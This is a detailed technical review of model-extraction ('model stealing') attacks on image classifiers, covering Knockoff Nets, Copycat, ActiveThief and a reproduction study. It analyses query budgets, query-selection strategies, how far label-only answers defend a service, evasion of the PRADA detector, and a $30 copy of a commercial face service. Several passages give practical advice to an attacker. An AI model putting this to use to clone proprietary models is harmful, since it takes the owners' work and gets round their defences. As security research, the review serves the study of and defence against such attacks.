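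The 2021 Copycat experiments started at 100,000 queries, and accuracy on most tasks hardly rose after that. Orekondy's group plotted results for budgets from zero to 100,000, a range in which additional queries still improved accuracy. The victim models and the type of answer differ, so the results can't be combined into one curve, but together they suggest that tens of thousands of ordinary photographs provide most of a copy's accuracy.

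Knockoff Nets takes thousands of queries, fewer than some later methods. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts it with two attacks, MAZE and DFME, in which the attacker trains a second network to generate artificial query images. These attacks need no image pool, but they take millions of queries.

### Less detailed answers

A service could try to make copying harder by returning less information. Orekondy and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on the object victim, with budgets of up to 40,000 ImageNet queries. They returned only the top label, kept the few highest probabilities and set the rest to zero, or rounded all the probabilities.

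| Answer | Copy's accuracy, as a share of that with full answers |
|---|---|
| Label only | 0.76 to 0.84, depending on the budget |
| Two highest probabilities | 0.91 |
| Five highest probabilities | 0.96 |
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 0.99 |

These shares are relative to the accuracy of the copy trained on full answers, not the victim's. At 60,000 queries, the copy with full answers scored 75.4%. If the same range held there, a label-only copy would score between 57% and 63%, or 0.73× to 0.80× the victim's accuracy.

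In the dog example from the beginning, the bird classifier's full answer was 0.6 for sparrow, 0.3 for gull and 0.1 for warbler. If the service returns only the two highest probabilities, the copy trains on (0.6, 0.3, 0). These no longer sum to one, but the loss is lowest when the copy's probabilities are in the same proportions, two-thirds sparrow and one-third gull. The second-highest probability therefore lets the copy learn that the victim assigns gull half the probability of sparrow, and the copy loses only the information about warbler.

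Rounding to two decimals turns every probability below half a percent into zero. With 256 classes, the average probability is about 0.004, so even an average class disappears from the answer. The copy still lost only 1% of its accuracy, which fits the observation by Hinton and colleagues that probabilities very close to zero barely affect the loss. The useful part of a soft answer seems to be the few classes to which the victim gives more than a negligible probability. Keeping only the top five lowered accuracy by 4%, so on some images more than five classes must matter.

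Orekondy and colleagues conclude that making answers less informative has only a minimal effect on copying. This is clearly right for rounding probabilities, which gives a service almost no protection. It is too strong for label-only answers, which reduce the copy's accuracy by between a sixth and a quarter. Label-only answers still don't prevent copying, and the label-only Copycat attacks suggest that an attacker may be able to make up the loss with more queries. Those attacks had different victim models, so they can't show how many label-only answers an attacker would need to match one answer with probabilities.

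Restricting answers to labels also makes the service less useful to honest customers, some of whom need the probabilities to gauge the classifier's confidence in each answer.

### The copy's architecture

Since the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, the copy will usually have a different one. Orekondy's group trained two object classifiers as victims, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, and copied each with seven networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, and DenseNet-161.

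A mismatch between the copy's architecture and the victim's did little harm. ResNet-34 copied the VGG-16 victim about as well as VGG-16 copied the ResNet-34 victim. In their short summary of the work, Orekondy and colleagues report relative accuracy above 0.95× for any reasonably complex copy, such as ResNet-34. They therefore advise against spending effort on working out the victim's architecture.

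The copy's quality did depend on how capable its own network was. AlexNet made the worst copies of both victims, as it had in the Copycat experiments, and the much more complex ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 made the best.

The thief's main constraint is the number of answers. A query costs the same whichever network later trains on the answer, so moving from ResNet-34 to ResNet-101 takes more computing time but no more queries. It therefore makes sense to choose the strongest network available, even if it is larger than the victim. Distillation, by contrast, usually aims for a smaller network and accepts a small loss of accuracy.

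"Larger" here means deeper and more modern, not having more parameters. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters and ResNet-34 only about 22 million. The deeper networks in the list also tend to be more accurate on ImageNet, on which the copies were pretrained. A good copy may therefore be accurate because its general features are better, not because it is especially able to imitate the victim. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because all the copies were pretrained. The distinction makes no practical difference to the attacker, who can download the pretrained networks for free.

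### Copying a commercial face service for $30

Finally, Orekondy and colleagues attacked a commercial service that they don't name. It finds the faces in a picture and returns attributes of each face, with probabilities. Querying it with about 30,000 images cost them $30.

The queries were related to the task, because the service returns nothing for pictures without a face and such pictures would have wasted money. The researchers used two pools of face photographs. One was CelebA, a dataset of about 220,000 pictures of celebrities. The other was 98,000 faces they cropped from OpenImages, with a 25% margin around each face and at most five faces from any one photograph. The attacker also knew what the classes meant in this case. The Copycat attack on Microsoft's service could use arbitrary photographs only because its researchers marked each one as a face. A service that first checks whether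 an image contains the right kind of thing blocks unrelated photographs, but attackers can still query it with related ones.

The copies reached 0.76× to 0.82× the service's accuracy. Those trained on the OpenImages faces scored 0.82× on test images from either source. Orekondy and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of that pool, although it was less than half the size of CelebA. ResNet-101 did no better than ResNet-34 this time, so larger copies don't have an advantage on every task.

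These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the other four victims. The researchers had no independently labelled test images, so they took the service's own answers on about 5,000 images and checked them by hand. If the check removed the service's obvious mistakes, the service would score close to 100% on the remaining images. In that case, 0.82× mostly measures agreement with the service on images it gets right, and isn't evidence of how well the copy recognises faces that are difficult for the service. The researchers also don't state how many values each attribute could take, and with only two values a copy could reach 50% by guessing.

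## Choosing which images to send, 2018 to 2020: the Knockoff policy and ActiveThief

An attacker who chooses images at random uses many queries that barely improve the copy. Active learning, which selects the examples to be labelled so that fewer labels are needed, can reduce this waste. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring connections between active learning and model extraction*, made the theoretical case for it with simple models such as decision trees. For deep image classifiers, the early evidence comes mainly from two attacks. The Knockoff policy learns which categories of photograph are worth sending, while ActiveThief selects individual photographs based on the copy's outputs for them.

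### How the Knockoff policy works

The policy of Orekondy and colleagues relies on image categories. Some pools, such as ImageNet, are already categorized, and for others the attacker could create categories by clustering similar images. The categories don't have to match the victim's classes. They are useful because similar photographs tend to get similar answers, so if one picture of a finch was worth sending, other pictures of finches probably are too.

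Trying out 1,000 categories one at a time would use up many queries, so the researchers arranged them in a tree. For ImageNet, they ran a pretrained network over the photographs, averaged its features for each category and clustered the categories into 30 groups. OpenImages came with its own hierarchy. Each branch of the tree has a score $H$, and the policy repeats four steps:

1. Starting at the root, pick a branch at random, with odds that depend on the scores, and continue down to a single category.
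2. Draw four images from that category and send them to the victim.
3. Compute a reward from the answers.
4. Adjust the scores along the path, according to whether the reward was above or below the recent average.

The odds come from a softmax, the same function that turns a classifier's logits into probabilities. Among branches with the same parent, the probability of picking $z$ is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{e^{H(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H(z')}}$$

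The scores start at values that make every category equally likely. After a draw of branch $z$ with reward $r$, when the recent average is $\bar r$, the standard gradient-bandit rule changes the scores as follows:

$$H(z) \leftarrow H(z) + \alpha (r - \bar r)(1 - \pi(z))$$

$$H(z') \leftarrow H(z') - \alpha (r - \bar r)\,\pi(z') \quad \text{for every other branch } z'$$

The step size $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of times the policy has drawn $z$, so early draws count most.

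Suppose there are only two categories, finches and kettles, each with a score of 0 and so a probability of 0.5. The policy draws finches for the first time, so the step size is 1, and gets a reward of 0.9, which is 0.4 above the average of 0.5. The finch score rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the kettle score falls by the same amount. The new probability of finches is $e^{0.2} / (e^{0.2} + e^{-0.2}) \approx 0.60$.

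Orekondy and colleagues print the second rule with a plus sign in both the 2018 preprint and the 2019 paper. With a plus, both scores in the example would rise by 0.2 and the odds would stay at 50:50, whatever the reward. The softmax requires a minus, because making one option more probable means raising its score in proportion to $1 - \pi$ and lowering each of the others in proportion to its own $\pi$. Training on a label likewise raises the logit of the named class and lowers the rest. The plus is almost certainly a misprint. Even if their code contained it, the effect would have been small at first, because with 30 equally likely groups the drawn group's score would still rise by 0.37 relative to each of the others, instead of 0.40.

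### Three rewards

The certainty reward is the victim's highest probability minus its second highest. It is 0.3 for the picture of a dog that the bird classifier scored at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and 0.95 for a picture of a sparrow scored at (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). The reward is meant to favour images like those the victim was trained on, because the victim should be confident about them.

A policy that sought only certainty could settle on one category and send nothing else. The diversity reward works against this by favouring answers that give a class more probability than it has had lately:

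$$R_{\text{div}} = \sum_k \max(0,\; p_k - \bar p_k)$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over recent answers. If recent answers averaged (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the reward for the dog image's answer would be 0.2, all from the gull class.

The disagreement reward is the cross-entropy loss between the victim's answer and the copy's, which was about 0.99 for the dog. It favours images on which the copy does not yet match the victim. To compute it, the attacker has to train a copy while still sending queries. Orekondy and colleagues then trained a new copy on the whole transfer set once the query budget had run out. When they combined several rewards, they rescaled each to between 0 and 1 and added them.

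### What the policy gained

The table gives the copy's accuracy after 60,000 queries, first with random draws and then with the policy.

| Task | Combined pool | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 76.6% → 82.7% | 75.4% → 76.2% | 73.6% → 74.2% |
| Birds | 68.3% → 74.7% | 68.0% → 69.7% | 65.6% → 70.1% |
| Scenes | 68.3% → 76.3% | 66.5% → 69.9% | 69.9% → 70.2% |
| Eye disease | 48.9% → 48.3% | 47.7% → 44.6% | 47.0% → 47.7% |

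The large gains all came with the combined pool, which contains the victims' own training images. With ImageNet or OpenImages, the average gain was about one point. The largest was 4.5 points, for birds with OpenImages, where the policy also reached 57% accuracy with two-thirds of the queries. Orekondy and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all victims, but the eye-disease copy got worse with two of the three pools.

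On birds, the policy matched 60,000 random queries with only 10,000, mostly by finding the victim's training set, which a real attacker's pool would rarely contain. In the combined pool, the top branches of the tree were the source datasets, so the victim's 6,000 training photographs had their own branch. Orekondy and colleagues found that the policy drew mainly from this branch for about the first 2,000 steps. At four images a step, that is 8,000 queries, enough to send nearly all the bird photographs. The policy then moved on to related pictures from other sources, such as ostriches and jaguars.

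Some of the gain didn't require learning. The combined pool has 2,129 categories, 200 of them from the bird dataset. A policy that picked categories at random would take about 9% of its images from that dataset, or some 5,600 in 60,000 queries, while one that picked individual images at random would take only about 160. Drawing categories at random would therefore have been a fairer baseline.

The same arithmetic worked against the policy on eye disease. Retina photographs make up about one in 65 of the pool's images but only five of its categories, so the policy at first drew them about once in 426 steps. Orekondy and colleagues instead attribute the policy's difficulty to the victim model, which gave confident predictions whatever the image, so the certainty reward hardly distinguished retinas from anything else. Both problems probably contributed.

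Without the tree, the policy needed twice as many queries to bring the bird copy to 50% accuracy with the combined pool. When the pool contained only a tenth of the victim's training images instead of all of them, the object copy's accuracy fell by at most 3%, perhaps because ImageNet and OpenImages contain many similar pictures.

The policy's preferences were mostly sensible even when the pool had no images from the victim's training set. When it attacked the bird classifier with ImageNet, its top categories included goldfinches, house finches and juncos, followed by various other animals. For indoor scenes it favoured libraries, pool tables and bookcases. For the eye disease classifier, the top categories were carbonara, manhole covers and electric fans, with pizzas and woks further down the list. Many of these are round, like the disc in a photograph of a retina, but with so many categories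 to choose from, this could be coincidence.

### Why seeking uncertainty did worse

Active learning usually favours the examples a classifier is least certain about. Orekondy and colleagues also tried rewarding uncertainty, but this did worse than rewarding certainty. They attributed the result to the uncertain images in an unrelated pool being mostly irrelevant.

In ordinary active learning, the pool consists of images from the task. If they are all birds, an image the classifier is uncertain about probably shows a bird on the border between two species, and its label helps to locate that border. In a pool of miscellaneous photographs, a bird classifier may be just as uncertain about a kettle, because a kettle doesn't look like any bird. A policy that favors uncertain images will then tend to select unrelated images like the kettle.

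An ordinary active learner measures its own uncertainty, which falls as it learns. The Knockoff policy's certainty reward is instead based on the victim's certainty, and the opposite reward presumably would be too. The victim doesn't change, so the thousandth image of a kettle would earn the same reward as the first.

The certainty reward worked best in the combined pool, even though very confident answers contain little more information than labels, so relevance probably mattered more there than the detail of each answer. With ImageNet and OpenImages, Orekondy and colleagues used all three rewards, but no combination improved much on random drawing. They chose the rewards for each kind of pool by how well the resulting copies performed. An attacker without test images from the task couldn't do that, so the table may slightly overstate the gains such an attacker would get.

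### ActiveThief: letting the copy choose

Orekondy and colleagues tested their policy only on labelled pools. They had no relevant labels for the face photographs they sent to the commercial service, so they chose those at random. Pal, Gupta and colleagues removed the need for category labels in *ACTIVETHIEF* (2020). They had released an earlier version in 2019 as *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*.

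With a budget of 30,000 queries, the attacker first sends the victim 6,000 random images and sets the victim's answers aside for checking the copy during training. Another 3,000 random images, also labeled by the victim, form the first transfer set. The attacker trains a copy on these and runs it over the rest of the pool, which uses no queries because the copy runs on the attacker's own machine. A selection strategy uses the copy's predictions to pick 2,100 images for the victim to label. The attacker adds them to the transfer set, trains a new copy from scratch and repeats this until ten batches have used up the budget.

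Pal and colleagues compared random drawing with four strategies.

**Uncertainty.** The attacker picks the images for which the copy's prediction $q$ has the highest entropy:

$$-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Entropy here measures the copy's uncertainty, not the victim's. If the copy predicts (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the entropy is 1.05, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. If it predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy is only 0.11.

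**K-center.** The attacker picks images whose predictions differ most from those of the images already sent. For each candidate $x$, the strategy finds the closest prediction among the sent images $c$, and then takes the candidate for which that distance is greatest:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \min_c \lVert q(x) - q(c) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the attacker has sent two images, with predictions (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0). A candidate at (0.8, 0.2, 0) has a squared distance of 0.02 from the nearer one, while a candidate at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a squared distance of 1.28 from both. K-center picks the second candidate, which the copy classifies as a warbler. It then treats that image as sent when choosing the next one.

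**DeepFool.** This strategy looks for images close to the border between two classes. DeepFool is an existing method for fooling a network with a very small change to an image. In the two-class case, the sign of a score $f(x)$ decides the class, and DeepFool moves the image by

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2} \nabla f(x)$$

where the gradient $\nabla f$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. It repeats the move until the class changes. If $\hat x$ is the altered image, the attacker picks the originals with the smallest $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$. The altered images never go to the victim.

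**DeepFool and K-center combined.** DeepFool picks images near a border, which can be near-duplicates, and K-center picks varied images, which can be uninformative. The combined strategy uses DeepFool to shortlist as many images as the total budget, then uses K-center to pick a varied batch from the shortlist.

### Results with 30,000 labels

The victims classified handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The pool consisted of ImageNet photographs reduced in size. Pal and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 as the pool, but agreement was consistently worse, which they attributed to its lower diversity. The victim and copy had the same architecture, with 12 convolutional layers, and the copy started from random weights instead of weights pretrained on ImageNet.

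The table shows agreement with the victim on its test images. All the answers were label-only.

| Images sent | Digits | Clothing | Objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000, random | 97.4% | 71.6% | 76.8% | 83.8% |
| 30,000, uncertainty | 97.4% | 82.6% | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| 30,000, K-center | 98.0% | 82.9% | 78.3% | 85.9% |
| 30,000, DeepFool | 97.8% | 81.2% | 77.0% | 84.0% |
| 30,000, combined | 98.2% | 83.4% | 78.4% | 86.7% |
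| Whole pool | 98.5% | 84.2% | 85.0% | 93.7% |
| 100,000 images of random noise | 20.6% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 45.5% |

Only the preprint includes results for clothing, the task on which selection helped most. Without clothing, the largest gain over random drawing at this budget is 2.9 points. For the other tasks, the two versions give the same scores for the strategies but different scores for the whole pool. On objects, agreement using the whole pool was 81.6% with 100,000 images in the preprint and 85.0% with 120,000 in the published paper.

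Some of the smaller gains may be luck. Agreement should rise with the budget, but the combined strategy's score on clothing fell from 83.2% at 20,000 queries to 80.8% at 25,000, then rose to 83.4% at 30,000. Scores therefore probably vary by a point or two between runs by chance. Comparing random drawing with the best of four strategies also favours selection, because chance tends to inflate the highest of four noisy scores.

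A fairer test is to follow one strategy across all five budgets, from 10,000 to 30,000 queries. K-center beat random selection by an average of 9.9 points on clothing, 3.3 on traffic signs, 1.2 on digits and 1.0 on objects. The gains on clothing and traffic signs are convincing because K-center was ahead at every budget, while on objects it was behind at one.

The combined strategy did better on clothing with 10,000 images than random drawing did with 30,000. On traffic signs it needed 20,000 images to beat random drawing with 30,000, and on objects it saved few queries. ImageNet has many photographs of the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so random drawing probably supplied good examples of every object class. Photographs resembling a particular item of clothing on a plain background are rarer, so a selection strategy would help more there.

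Pal and colleagues say that ActiveThief needs only 30% of the image pool to train a copy that agrees with the original classifier almost as often as one trained on the whole pool. This is true for digits and clothing, but on objects and traffic signs the best copy was still about seven points behind, so careful selection didn't make up for the missing queries.

Uncertainty did badly as a Knockoff reward, but in ActiveThief it beat random drawing in 14 of the 20 combinations of task and budget. This may be because ActiveThief uses the copy's uncertainty, whereas Knockoff used the victim's. Once the copy has learned that the victim labels kettles as sparrows, it becomes confident about kettles, and the strategy selects other images. Still, uncertainty did worse than random drawing more often than any other strategy did.

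### Why random noise failed

The copy trained on 100,000 images of random noise agreed with the object classifier on 10.6% of test images, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. To find out why, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) counted the labels that the victim classifiers gave the noise images (*Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF*). The object classifier labeled 98.4% of them as frogs, and the digit classifier labeled 96.0% as sixes. At least five of the ten object classes would have been practically absent from the transfer set. A copy that always predicts "frog" fits such a set almost perfectly but is right only on the tenth of the test set that shows frogs.

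Correia-Silva and colleagues later saw the same concentration when they sent noise to their own victim models. A larger query budget doesn't solve the problem, because most of another 100,000 noise images would also be labeled as frogs.

Noise did less badly on traffic signs, reaching 45.5% agreement. Guessing among the 43 classes would give about 2%, so the copy must have learned to tell many of the signs apart. This is hard to explain, because Pal and colleagues report a similarly uneven distribution of labels for this victim. Randomly drawn photographs still did better, reaching 67.7% with 10,000 queries, a tenth as many as the noise used.

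Attacks that use natural photographs are also harder to detect than those that use artificial images. PRADA, a detector that Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures how far each new query is from the same customer's earlier queries with the same label. For ordinary customers these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they don't. It detected the attack by Papernot and colleagues, which sends altered copies of earlier images, after 210 to 710 queries, but it didn't detect ActiveThief in 30,000 queries, even though the combined strategy had picked the images.

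### Better images or more detailed answers

Pal and colleagues also ran the attack with soft answers at a budget of 10,000. The table compares how much selecting images helps with how much getting probabilities helps. "Best" means the strategy that performed best with labels at that budget.

| Task | 10,000 labels, random | 10,000 labels, best | 10,000 soft answers, best | 30,000 labels, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
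| Digits | 91.6% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Clothing | 62.4% | 73.5% | 82.1% | 83.4% |
| Objects | 63.8% | 64.2% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Traffic signs | 67.7% | 72.7% | 86.9% | 86.7% |

On objects, selection added less than half a point and soft answers added another 13. On traffic signs, selection added 5 points and soft answers another 14. Selection added more than soft answers only on digits and clothing.

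The last two columns are close for every task, so one soft answer was worth about three labels. This ratio may not hold for tasks with hundreds of classes or for pretrained copies, but it suggests that a service that withholds probabilities makes the attacker send roughly three times as many images. At the $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries that Orekondy and colleagues quote, the extra 20,000 queries would cost $20 to $40.

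An attacker should therefore look first for a service that returns probabilities. If only labels are available and queries are cheap, sending more random images is simpler than selecting them and works about as well on a task like CIFAR-10. Selection is most useful when a service limits the number of queries, or when the victim rarely assigns ordinary photographs to some of its classes. It also takes more computation because the attacker trains a new copy for every batch. Doubling the number of batches from 10 to 20 raised the copy's agreement with the victim from 73.5% to 78.8% on clothing, but by less than 0.1 points on objects and traffic signs.

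Selection mattered even less for making images that fool the victim. Pal and colleagues altered test images to mislead their copies and counted how many the victim then misclassified. On objects and traffic signs, copies trained on random photographs scored within about 1.5 percentage points of those trained on selected ones. On digits, the victim misclassified 59.6% of the images made with the DeepFool strategy's copy, compared with 49.8% for random selection. All of these copies did better than one made by the method of Papernot and colleagues, which starts from images of the task. However, the alterations changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is enough for people to notice.

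### Does the copy need to match the victim's size?

ActiveThief also tested the effect of architecture, and its result seems to contradict Knockoff Nets. Pal and colleagues built their network in three sizes, with two, three or four blocks of layers, and used each size as both victim and copy. They trained every copy on labels for the whole pool, so the selection method did not affect the results. The table shows the agreement between each copy and its victim, with the best copy of each victim in bold. The clothing results again come from the preprint.

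| Task and victim | Copy: 2 blocks | Copy: 3 blocks | Copy: 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 blocks | **98.7%** | 98.2% | 97.6% |
| Digits, 3 blocks | 97.2% | **98.8%** | 98.1% |
| Digits, 4 blocks | 96.8% | 98.1% | **98.4%** |
| Clothing, 2 blocks | **87.2%** | 80.2% | 75.3% |
| Clothing, 3 blocks | 81.5% | **84.2%** | 79.9% |
| Clothing, 4 blocks | 79.8% | 73.4% | **84.0%** |
| Objects, 2 blocks | **78.3%** | 76.8% | 74.5% |
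| Objects, 3 blocks | 80.7% | 81.6% | **81.8%** |
| Objects, 4 blocks | 74.3% | **79.2%** | 78.8% |
| Traffic signs, 2 blocks | **95.0%** | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| Traffic signs, 3 blocks | 90.1% | **91.4%** | 91.3% |
| Traffic signs, 4 blocks | 81.0% | **86.5%** | 84.7% |

A copy the same size as the victim did best in nine of the twelve rows and came within two points of the best in the other three. Pal and colleagues suggest that a smaller copy can't represent what a larger victim computes, while a larger copy overfits the transfer set and so generalises poorly. With a two-block victim, a four-block copy scored 12 points lower than a two-block copy on clothing and 8 points lower on traffic signs.

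Orekondy and colleagues found that the largest networks made the best copies, whatever the victim's architecture. Pretraining may explain why their result differed from ActiveThief's. Their larger copies may have started with better general features, which would have left them less to learn from the victim's answers and made them less likely to overfit those answers. ActiveThief's copies started from random weights and had to learn everything from about 100,000 labels, which is harder for a network with more parameters.

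This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Orekondy and colleagues used soft answers, which discourage overfitting, and measured accuracy. ActiveThief's grid used labels and measured agreement. Two networks of the same design may tend to make the same mistakes, which would raise agreement without making the copy more accurate, so some of the advantage of matching sizes could come from measuring agreement.

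"Larger" also meant different things in the two studies. In Knockoff Nets, larger networks had deeper and more modern designs, whereas Pal and colleagues only added blocks to a single design. Each block halves the width of the image twice, so a picture 32 pixels wide has shrunk to a single cell before the fourth block begins. That block can recombine features but can't detect new patterns across the picture, so it makes the network harder to train without much improving its ability to recognize images.

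Larger copies did not always do better in Knockoff Nets either, since size made no difference against the commercial face service. To settle the question, someone would have to copy the same victims with small and large networks, test each size both pretrained and trained from scratch, and measure accuracy as well as agreement with the victim. Until then, the safest choice for an attacker is a strong pretrained network. An attacker who has to train from scratch has more reason to try several sizes, and can compare them on victim answers kept out of training.

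## Reproduction and dispute, 2019 to 2020: the conditions under which the attack weakens

In 2019 another group, Atli, Szyller and colleagues, checked the original Knockoff Nets results in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models: Real Threat or Boogeyman?* Four of the five had also worked on PRADA, the detector that missed ActiveThief. The group repeated the attack, changed several of its assumptions and tried to detect it.

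### The reproduction

They trained their own victim models for three of the four original tasks, leaving out indoor scenes, and added two more tasks: German traffic signs and the ten object classes of CIFAR-10. Every victim and copy was a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker sent the victim 100,000 random ImageNet photographs, 100 from each category, and received a probability for each class in return.

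| Task | Classes | Victim | Copy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 0.97× |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.91× |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0.75× |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97× |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93× |

The figures for objects and birds are slightly higher than the original 0.96× and 0.89×, which is unsurprising with 40,000 more queries. The traffic-sign result is new and stronger than any of the original results. The copy scored within 3.3 points of the victim, even though no sign class has a counterpart among ImageNet's categories and guessing would score about 2%.

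Relative accuracy was lower than in the original paper only for eye disease, where the original figure was 0.82×. It fell because Atli and colleagues' victim scored 13 points higher than the original victim, on a different test set. Their copy also scored higher than the original copy, 53.5% against 47.7%. They instead attributed the drop to different victims having labelled the two transfer sets.

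The way they prepared the data may have inflated the victim's score. They augmented the eye scans to even out the number in each grade, which left 106,386 images, about three times as many as Orekondy and colleagues had. The paper doesn't say whether they split the images into training and test sets before or after augmenting them. It was probably after, because the training set is 80% of the augmented total. If so, versions of the same scan could have ended up in both sets, which would raise the victim's score but not that of a copy trained without retinal images.

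### Victims trained from scratch

In the reproduction, the victim and the copy started from the same kind of pretrained network. Atli and colleagues then attacked two small victims trained from random weights, a five-layer network for traffic signs and a nine-layer one for CIFAR-10. They also tried VGG-16 as the copy's architecture.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG-16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
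| Signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% (0.97×) | 90.1% (0.92×) |
| Signs, 5 layers, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% (0.59×) | 56.2% (0.61×) |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% (0.93×) | 82.9% (0.87×) |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% (0.73×) | 64.7% (0.76×) |

Atli and colleagues conclude that the attack works less well against a victim model that was designed for its task and doesn't build on a pretrained model. This was the most serious weakness anyone had found in the attack by then.

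The test can't show which difference mattered, because the victim's architecture, pretraining and accuracy all changed together, as did the training algorithm. The image size probably changed too, since the researchers enlarged the 32-pixel pictures of signs and objects only for the pretrained networks. Experiments that vary only the pretraining began in 2023.

In the table, VGG-16 copies of the pretrained ResNet-34 victims scored only about five points lower than ResNet-34 copies, so a different architecture isn't enough to ruin a copy. The small victims' lower accuracy can't explain the fall arithmetically either, because dividing by a smaller number raises relative accuracy. A less accurate victim might still give less useful answers to unfamiliar pictures.

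The victims in ActiveThief had also learned from scratch, and its traffic-sign copy agreed with the victim on 93.7% of test images after training on labels for the whole pool. The ResNet-34 copy of the five-layer victim could have agreed with its victim on at most 63%. The victim was right on 91.5% of the images and the copy on 54.5%, so exactly one of them was right on at least 37%, and on those images they disagreed.

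ActiveThief's copy had the victim's architecture, worked on images of the same small size and, like the victim, started from random weights. Even copies with more or fewer blocks agreed with the victim on at least 81% of the signs. Training a victim from scratch therefore doesn't protect it against copying with unrelated photographs. The attack seems to weaken when a large pretrained network has to imitate a small network trained only on road signs. Perhaps the pretrained copy fits its existing features to the victim's answers in a way that works for ImageNet photographs but not for signs, but the experiment doesn't test this.

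The result makes Knockoff Nets less dependable for a real attacker than the original paper suggested, since all of the paper's victim models with known architectures had started from pretrained networks.

### Label-only answers

Orekondy and colleagues found that a label-only copy of the object classifier was 0.76 to 0.84 times as accurate as a copy trained on full answers. Atli and colleagues repeated the comparison on all five tasks and found larger losses on three. The last column below is the label-only copy's accuracy divided by that of the copy trained on full answers.

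| Task | Full answers | Labels only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (256 classes) | 68.5% (0.92×) | 41.9% (0.56×) | 0.61 |
| Birds (200) | 54.8% (0.71×) | 18.0% (0.23×) | 0.33 |
| Traffic signs (43) | 92.4% (0.94×) | 91.6% (0.93×) | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 71.1% (0.75×) | 53.6% (0.57×) | 0.75 |
| Eye disease (5) | 59.3% (0.83×) | 54.7% (0.77×) | 0.92 |

The copies trained on full answers scored differently in this paper than in the reproduction. The bird copy scored 54.8% in this paper and 70.9% in the reproduction, and the CIFAR-10 copy scored 71.1% compared with 88.2%. The eye-disease copy scored higher in this paper, at 59.3% compared with 53.5%. The paper doesn't explain these differences. A smaller transfer set could account for the lower scores, but not obviously for the higher one. The two copies in each row are comparable only if they had the same queries and training,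 which seems likely, though the paper doesn't state it.

Atli and colleagues relate the loss to the number of classes, because a bare label leaves out more information when there are more classes to rank. The results for birds and objects fit this explanation. If the attacker sent 100,000 pictures, each of the 200 bird species would get 500 labels on average, but a species that the victim model rarely predicts would get far fewer. Soft answers help with such species because each answer includes a probability for every species.

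The CIFAR-10 result doesn't fit the paper's claim that the loss is low or zero on the three tasks with fewer classes. The CIFAR-10 copy lost a quarter of its accuracy with only ten classes, while the traffic-sign copy lost almost nothing with 43. The CIFAR-10 copy's agreement with its victim was also low compared with other work. Its accuracy was 53.6% and the victim's was 94.6%, so the two can have agreed on at most 59% of test images. ActiveThief's CIFAR-10 copy, which had a different victim, reached 76.8% agreement using labels for 30,000 randomly chosen images and no pretraining. So something other than the missing probabilities probably held back the CIFAR-10 copies in this experiment, and it may have affected the other tasks too.

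The bird result still matters, because a copy that keeps a third of its accuracy is of little use as a bird classifier. The result contradicts the claim in Knockoff Nets that less informative answers have only a minimal effect, but it doesn't show that withholding probabilities stops the attack. Atli and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that such restrictions don't ultimately prevent it. The 2021 Copycat attack succeeded with labels alone on 101 classes, but it used about 3 million queries.

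They also expect the attack to do worse against commercial services, many of which return only the top few classes. Clarifai returned ten, and Google Cloud Vision returned up to 20 from more than 10,000. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because it compared answers covering every class only with single labels. Orekondy and colleagues had tested answers listing only the top few classes, and the copies lost little accuracy. Neither group tested a victim model with 10,000 classes.

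### A poor choice of images

Orekondy and colleagues had concluded that any large, diverse set of images would work. Atli and colleagues tested a large set with almost no diversity, using the eye scans to copy the other four victim models. These copies scored between 3.9% and 41.9%, whereas copies made with ImageNet photographs had scored between 70.9% and 94.8%.

A copy of a retina classifier can learn something from photographs of animals and furniture, but a copy of a bird or traffic sign classifier learns very little from retina images, even though the query images are unrelated to the task in both cases. Retina images all look much alike, so a bird classifier probably assigns them to a handful of species and the copy gets no examples of the rest. Random noise failed as a source of query images for the same reason.

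A later experiment shows a similar asymmetry with two pools of equal size. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) copied a digit classifier with 60,000 pictures of clothing and a clothing classifier with 60,000 pictures of digits. Each copy had the same architecture as its victim. The digit copy reached 97.2% accuracy, or 0.98× its victim's, and the clothing copy reached 48.7%, or 0.54×. Digits are easier to classify than clothes, which explains some of the gap. The clothing pictures are also more varied, with large filled areas, textures and many kinds of outline, while the digits are all thin strokes on a plain background.

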